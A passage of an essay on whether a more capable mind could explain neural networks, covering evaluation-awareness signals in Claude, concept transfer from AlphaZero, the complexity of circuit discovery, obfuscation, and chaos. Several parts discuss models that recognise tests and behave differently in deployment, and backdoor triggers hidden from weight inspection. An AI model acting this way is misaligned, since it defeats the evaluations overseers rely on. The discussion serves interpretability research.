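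The essay offers a partial reply using the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. People trust AlphaFold despite its complexity because they have checked its predictions. So it may be enough to test an interpreter without explaining it. But for the questions people care about most, such as whether a model is secretly plotting, they have no known answers to test it on.

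Simple tools can mislead too. A reader who replied to the essay had examined the weights of a small language model directly and concluded that it had learned the grammar of quotation marks and of brackets. Trying a few sentences on the model showed that both conclusions were wrong. The reader judges a claim by whether it can be tested, however simple or complex the tool that produced it. This seems right to me, and it means that an interpreter can supply useful evidence even if nobody can explain how it works.

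Šekrst and Geld think this reply is weakest where people most need it. Anthropic reports that in 26% of problems on a well-known coding test, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude believed it was being tested. The figure was 16% for runs of a test for destructive behaviour, during which Claude never said so, and below 1% for real conversations. When the researchers made some tests more realistic, the signs tended to become rarer. The signs also changed as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions track some real difference between tests and ordinary use. But a model that had only noticed the artificial style of the prompts, without believing it was being tested, could produce the same results.

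They suggest separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains it, and treating the explanation as a guess until someone has tested it by changing the model. Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read, so that a very simple tool can check the verbalizer's claims about them. In a small language model, such a tool still reliably detected false claims that someone had edited to get a good reconstruction score. This only helps with facts that developers chose in advance, which probably wouldn't include a secret motive.

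### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Even if an AI could explain a network correctly, people might not be able to follow the explanation. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts without deciding in advance what to look for. They kept the concepts that were new to people but could be taught, and showed four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated them.

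According to *Media Monitor*, the grandmasters learned by solving these positions as puzzles, with no verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to judge how completely. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

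The experiment shows that AlphaZero had learned some chess concepts that were new to people and that experts could learn them too. This refutes the claim that a superhuman system's concepts must all be impossible for people to understand. But the result is little evidence about AlphaZero's other concepts, because the researchers deliberately selected ones that could be taught. They also tested only four grandmasters, a small and very unusual group. And a player can learn to find the right move without being able to explain why it is right, just as AlphaZero does.

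Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the study, wants to teach people more of what networks have learned. She draws on the educational idea that people learn best from material just beyond what they can already do. Such teaching may be harder in science than in chess, because science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle and scientists expect to be able to explain their methods to one another.

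### Must people be able to follow?

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, worries that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. According to *Media Monitor*, he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks that tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

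The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz thinks people should accept that they won't always understand. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) replies to Krenn and colleagues, who argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. He points out that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, and says people may be in the cat's position when a machine tries to explain something to them. He looks forward to research by AI that is too advanced for him to follow.

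Schwartz's main example is the top quark, which physicists identify from the particles left after it decays, traditionally by looking for signs of a W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated data do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone, and Schwartz argues that this advantage is the whole reason to use the network.

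The margin might come from thousands of small corrections, though, rather than from concepts people couldn't understand. Each correction could be easy to follow, like the 12,111 genetic variants that together help predict height. The comparison with cats also leaves out that people, unlike cats, can invent tools to extend their abilities. Schwartz himself points out how much physicists gain from good notation, such as Feynman diagrams. Better notation might also help people understand some of a machine's ideas, though nobody knows how many.

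Schwartz's attitude is reasonable when people can check the results independently. Physicists can test a network on simulated collisions in which they already know which particles are top quarks, so they can trust it without understanding it. Testing isn't enough to trust a model that might have a hidden motive, because it could recognise the tests, pass them all, and then behave differently in real use.

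## Computational limits on any mind that tries to explain a network

Being able to run sixty million tests a week is of little use to a mind that doesn't know which tests to run. The last premise of the argument that a more capable mind would find networks transparent is that such a mind could find a compact account with a feasible amount of computation. Even a modest network has an enormous number of candidate accounts. If a network has 1,000 components and some subset of them forms the circuit for a certain behaviour, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰¹. A computer that had tested a billion billion subsets per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 10³⁶. Each extra component doubles the number of subsets, so a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more components in the same time. In theory a quantum computer could search blindly in about 10¹⁵⁰ steps,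 which is still far too many to be feasible.

Good search methods rarely try every candidate, though. There are more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to order 1,000 names, but any laptop can alphabetize them in a fraction of a second because it compares names instead of trying out orders. So a huge number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard if there is a shortcut. Computational complexity theory, a branch of mathematics, studies which problems have shortcuts. Its results cover every possible method, so they apply to a superintelligence as much as to a laptop.

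### Easy to check, hard to find

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and the class NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anyone can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

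A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied these ideas to explanations of single decisions. They considered models that take a list of yes-or-no facts, such as the answers on a loan form, and return a yes or a no. One kind was a decision tree, which sends each applicant down a chain of questions. Another was a single neuron that adds up weighted answers and compares the total with a threshold. The difficulty depends on both the model and the question:

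| Question | Decision tree | One neuron | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-hard | fast | NP-hard, and hard even to check |
| Given some of the facts, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | fast | at least NP-hard | at least NP-hard |

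Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is easier to answer for the first kind. Every question here is hard to answer for networks. But one question is easier to answer for a single neuron than for a decision tree, and another is easier for the tree, so neither is more interpretable overall.

### Finding a small circuit

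Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find the part of a network that does a particular job. One of their problems goes as follows:

- *Given:* a network M made of layers of neurons, one input x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M.
- *Find:* a circuit of at most u of M's neurons that gives the same output as M on x when all the other neurons are off. If there isn't one, report that.

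In the first lamp network, when only switch 1 is up, neuron A alone gives the right output of 1, so it is a sufficient circuit for that input. With both switches up, A alone gives 2 instead of 0, so a circuit that has to work for every input needs both neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, although anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once. They also studied a version in which the circuit must match the network on every possible input. That version is probably harder still, because even checking a circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every input. They think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a set of test sentences often fail on others, as many of the circuits for "him" and "her" did when both names had the same gender.

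The search remains hard even when it is limited to small circuits in shallow networks. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons out of 1,000, and each extra neuron in the circuit multiplies that number by roughly a hundred. Complexity theorists would like a method whose running time increases very steeply only with the size of the circuit and stays manageable as the network grows. Adolfi and colleagues give strong evidence that no such method exists, even for networks with few layers and small weights.

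Some easier questions have fast methods. A researcher can find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another just by running the examples through the network and checking which neurons respond. This may help explain why researchers have labeled most neurons in some models but still struggle to explain how the neurons work together.

There is also a fast way to find a circuit with at least one part that matters. Suppose a network gives the right answer on some input with every neuron on, but not with every neuron off. The search starts by switching off half the neurons. If the answer is still right, it switches off half of those that remain; if the answer is wrong, it switches half of the last group back on. In a network of 1,000 neurons, about ten runs lead to a circuit that works but breaks when one particular neuron is removed. The circuit may still contain hundreds of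 neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular circuit-finding tool gets interesting results partly because it is well suited to this easier problem.

### Why trained networks may be easier

If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but one might still solve nearly all the cases that arise in practice. Proofs of hardness typically turn a known hard problem, such as the one about Facebook friends, into a network built so that its small circuits correspond to solutions. Training on photographs or text seems unlikely to produce a network like that.

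Engineers also solve NP-hard problems routinely. One is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Programs called SAT solvers handle many large formulas that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the circuit problem for a single input translates efficiently into SAT, so researchers could use those solvers on it. Fortnow writes in *Computational Complexity* that SAT solvers could work fine on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. Researchers are also developing circuit-finding methods with mathematical guarantees, the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

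Adolfi and colleagues proved that fast methods can't guarantee finding a circuit that is at most slightly larger than the smallest, or giving the right answer in all but a small number of cases. But these results also cover every possible network, and trained networks are a tiny and unusual minority of those.

Nobody has proved that real networks are hard to explain, or that they are easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes networks easier to explain, though in 2025 they thought the evidence was against it. More recent evidence that many neurons have one main function is encouraging, because it gives a search for explanations a place to start. ARC's failure to explain a network of 432 weights is a reason for caution, since nobody designed that network to be hard to explain.

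### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many estimates of how long hard problems take to solve rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under ETH, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

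On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. A day later came Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation discovered by an internal Claude model. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

2 to the power of (constant × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH and also SETH, a stronger version of it about formulas with longer conditions.

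This doesn't overturn the hardness results about networks. The proofs that explanation and circuit discovery are NP-hard don't need ETH, so these problems still have no fast method if P ≠ NP. The results about small circuits in shallow networks assume instead that FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, this means that no method can find a group of k mutual friends among n people with a running time that grows explosively only with k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, notes that ETH used to imply this assumption, so the refutation removed one reason for believing it but didn't disprove it.

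Some more exact estimates did lose their support. For example, ETH implied that the obvious way to find k mutual friends, which takes about nᵏ steps, was essentially the best possible. That may still be true even though this argument for it failed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such estimates survive in slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. This hypothesis allows OpenAI's algorithm but rules out exponents such as n^0.99. If n is 10,000, an exponent of n^0.99 would reduce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to roughly 2⁹¹²⁰, which is still more than any computer could perform.

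The new algorithm won't help anyone read a network in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

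The refutation does show that widely held beliefs about hardness can be wrong. Gasarch describes two more cases in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first is deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers widely believed that no method could lower the exponent in the running time of n², but Anthropic obtained n^1.9992. The second is finding shortest paths in a network of roads or links, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Researchers had believed in these limits largely because many of them had tried and failed to beat them.

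Gasarch considers the case for P ≠ NP stronger, because a fast method for SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. P ≠ NP is still unproven, and Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. He explains that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of weights for a neural network, and that nobody really knows why neural networks are as powerful as they are.

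### Wolfram's irreducible computations

Stephen Wolfram's doubts about explaining networks come from programs far simpler than any neural network. In one of them, called Rule 30, each cell in a row is 0 or 1. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, the cell's next value is a copy of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the rule gives:

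| Step | Row | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

The middle cell produces a sequence that looks random. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody, however intelligent, can learn its outcome with much less work than running it takes. He believes such processes are common and that Rule 30 is one.

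Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* extends this to trained networks. He trained very simple systems built from rules like this one, and they learned their tasks by mechanisms he couldn't summarise. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever irregular stones lie nearby, where an engineer would use bricks. The wall stands, but the best explanation for each stone's position may be that it fitted there. If large networks are like this, they may have no short explanation for even a more intelligent mind to find.

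But a process can be irreducible in detail and still have simple regularities. Rule 30's pattern widens by one cell at each end per step, so anyone can work out, without running it, that the pattern will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps. Wolfram holds that irreducible systems always contain such pockets of reducibility, and that science depends on them. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld reported many more in a 2004 paper, *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*. They grouped the cells of similar programs into blocks and kept only some of the information about each block. The blocks often followed simpler rules whose results people could predict, even when the individual cells seemed irreducible.

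Irreducibility also matters less for a network's single answers than for Rule 30 after a million steps, because running a network once takes little computation. An explanation has to supply patterns that hold across many inputs, like the width of the Rule 30 triangle. Wolfram's argument gives reason to expect that some of a network's behaviour has no such pattern, but it doesn't show how much. Training can produce a mechanism people can summarise, as it did in the network that adds with waves.

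### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptographers have studied program obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it does the same thing but reveals as little as possible about how it works. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can perfectly hide the workings of every program, because for some programs any working version of the code reveals more than a person could learn by using the program.

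A weaker kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation, may be possible for every program. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, then after one is obfuscated, no reader with a feasible amount of computing could tell which of them was the original. This is easy for the two lamp networks, since someone could publish only the table of four switch positions and their outputs, which is the same for both. For a program with thousands of input bits, the table would not fit in the universe, and hiding how the program works takes advanced cryptography. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do it in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021).

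A neural network can carry out any computation made of logical steps, so someone could in principle build a network that contains an obfuscated program. The original, unobfuscated program would be a compact explanation of the network, but a mind that had only the weights might be unable to find it, even with all the computing power that physics allows.

A simpler trick could also hide information in a network from a mind that understood how it worked. Websites usually store passwords in a scrambled form that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network scrambles part of its input in this way, compares the result with a stored value and misbehaves if the two match. A capable reader could find this mechanism and explain every step, yet never discover which input sets it off. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues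 showed that someone who trains certain simple kinds of model could hide even the existence of a trigger from any efficient test of the weights.

All of these constructions rest on unproved assumptions, stronger than P ≠ NP, about which problems are hard, and a new algorithm could undermine them. They also require a designer who sets out to hide something. Training by gradient descent involves no such designer, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary trained networks. They would matter more if capable AI systems began to write weights themselves, as GPT-6 Astra has done for small networks.

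### ARC's bet against coincidence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is investigating the opposite possibility, that networks never do anything striking without a reason. Similarly, when a formula holds for the first billion numbers, mathematicians often look for a proof because they don't believe it could be luck. In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC states this idea as a precise conjecture about logic circuits.

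The circuits are reversible, so their inputs can always be recovered from their outputs, and they turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. A circuit has the striking property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. When n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such inputs. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

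A circuit with this property must surely have some special structure, and Neyman conjectures that a reasonably short piece of advice can always point to it. More exactly, the conjecture is that some fast checking procedure accepts every circuit with the property when given the right advice, and rejects at least 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. The checker is allowed some mistakes because a perfect one would show that every unsolvable SAT formula has a short proof that it is unsolvable, which most complexity theorists doubt.

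If the conjecture is true, it supports the premise that compact explanations exist, at least for behaviour too striking to be luck, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them. The advice for an obfuscated program might include the secret original, which a reader could check but never discover. ARC's researchers hope that trained networks are easier in this respect. Training finds the weights in small steps, so researchers might be able to build an explanation alongside them, adjusting it slightly each time the weights change.

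Networks may also do many things that aren't striking enough for the principle to cover. If a network misplaces one comma in a thousand, for example, there may be no explanation beyond the values its weights happened to take.

### Why no mind can fully predict itself

A mind capable enough to explain a network might itself need explaining, and it couldn't do all of that alone, because it couldn't always predict its own answers. Suppose it had a method that always predicted its answers correctly before it gave them. It could then decide to answer one question with yes if the method predicts no, and with no if the method predicts yes. Either prediction would be wrong, so no such method can exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

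Even a mind that doesn't try to contradict itself can't simulate all its own thinking in advance. If it spent the first half of an hour simulating the whole hour, the simulation would have to include that half-hour of simulating, which would have to include another simulation, and so on endlessly.

Neither argument rules out a mind explaining itself. The mind can't predict what it will do under the contrary rule, but the rule takes only one sentence to explain. A mind could also study its stored weights or recordings of its past thinking, which don't change as it learns about them. A separate, faster machine could predict the mind's answers, as long as the mind never saw the predictions. The arguments also don't rule out a mind predicting or explaining a smaller network that has no access to the result.

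### Superintelligence is not omniscience

Physics limits prediction too. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the world, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no real mind could come close, even with unlimited memory and computing power, because many systems are chaotic.

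In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches about 1,000 times its starting size, which takes ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the instruments would then add only another ten days. Heninger and Johnson report that real simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about ten days than someone guessing from historical records. No instrument can be perfectly precise, and there is always some quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify quickly.

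Some facts about chaotic systems remain predictable. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on a given day next year may still know how often it rains at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. But in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably, and no mind could recover most of the information that chaos destroys.

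Heninger and Johnson are especially interested in the human brain. Individual neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always. Nobody knows whether this chaos amplifies tiny uncertainties enough to affect what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

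A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that a mind can fall short of knowing everything and still be far more capable than people. The commenter adds that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example, a sailor who can't forecast the weather a month ahead can still take a boat that will survive a storm.

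Chaos is much less of an obstacle to explaining a fixed network than to predicting the weather. The weather is hard to predict because nobody can measure the air exactly, whereas a network's file contains every weight. One different token early in a reply may send the rest in another direction, but engineers can repeat a run exactly. Networks are hard to explain because finding patterns in their weights takes a lot of computation, and because some of their behaviour may follow no pattern.

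Chaos may prevent a mind from predicting what a particular person will ask a chatbot next month, but not from understanding how the chatbot would respond to each possible question.
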